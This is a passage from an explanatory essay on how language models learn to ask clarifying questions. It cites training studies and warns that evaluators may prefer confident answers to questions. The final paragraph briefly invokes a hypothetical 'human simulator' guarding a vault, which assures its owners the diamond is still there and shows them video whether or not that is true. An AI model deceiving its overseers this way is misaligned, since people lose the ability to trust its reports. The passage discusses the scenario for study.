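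People are not a perfect standard either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person tells another what to build. The builders asked questions, but seldom about the ambiguous phrases, and unresolved ambiguities tended to need clearing up later. Language models given the same conversations sometimes asked about the ambiguous phrase, such as what "the previous one" referred to.

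Training does seem to help models learn when to ask for clarification. *Let Me Clarify* describes a method that simulates how a conversation would continue after each possible question, scores the questions by whether the final answer is right, and trains the model to ask only when it needs to. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models failed completely on ambiguous questions before extra training and reached high accuracy after it. The study scored the decision to ask separately from the answer that followed, and the answer remained the weak point, so a model can learn when to ask without learning to use the reply well. These studies mostly concern questions in text, so they give little evidence of how well models would clarify a pointing gesture or a long-term goal.

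Human feedback could also work against such training. An evaluator who hasn't noticed that her request was ambiguous may see a clarifying question as a delay and prefer a confident answer, much as the trusting evaluator preferred the quick rinse. *Knowing but Not Showing* recommends rewarding models for asking questions and admitting uncertainty as well as for correct answers.

A learner also has to have a doubt before asking. The learner behind the cereal box had none, so a rule about when to ask would not have helped. Restating can catch a mistake that neither side suspects. If the learner had said "so a dax is anything blue", the teacher would have corrected it at once. Showing does the same without words, provided the learner hands over the ball. Handing over the blue mug would not reveal the mistake, because the mug fits both meanings.

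When the person sees less than the system, these methods work well for finding out what she wants, because she is the authority on that. The guard of the vault could ask whether its owners want the diamond itself or only a picture of one, and they could easily answer. But the owners are not the authority on what has happened. If they ask whether the diamond is still there, a human simulator will say yes, rephrase the answer on request, and show them the video.
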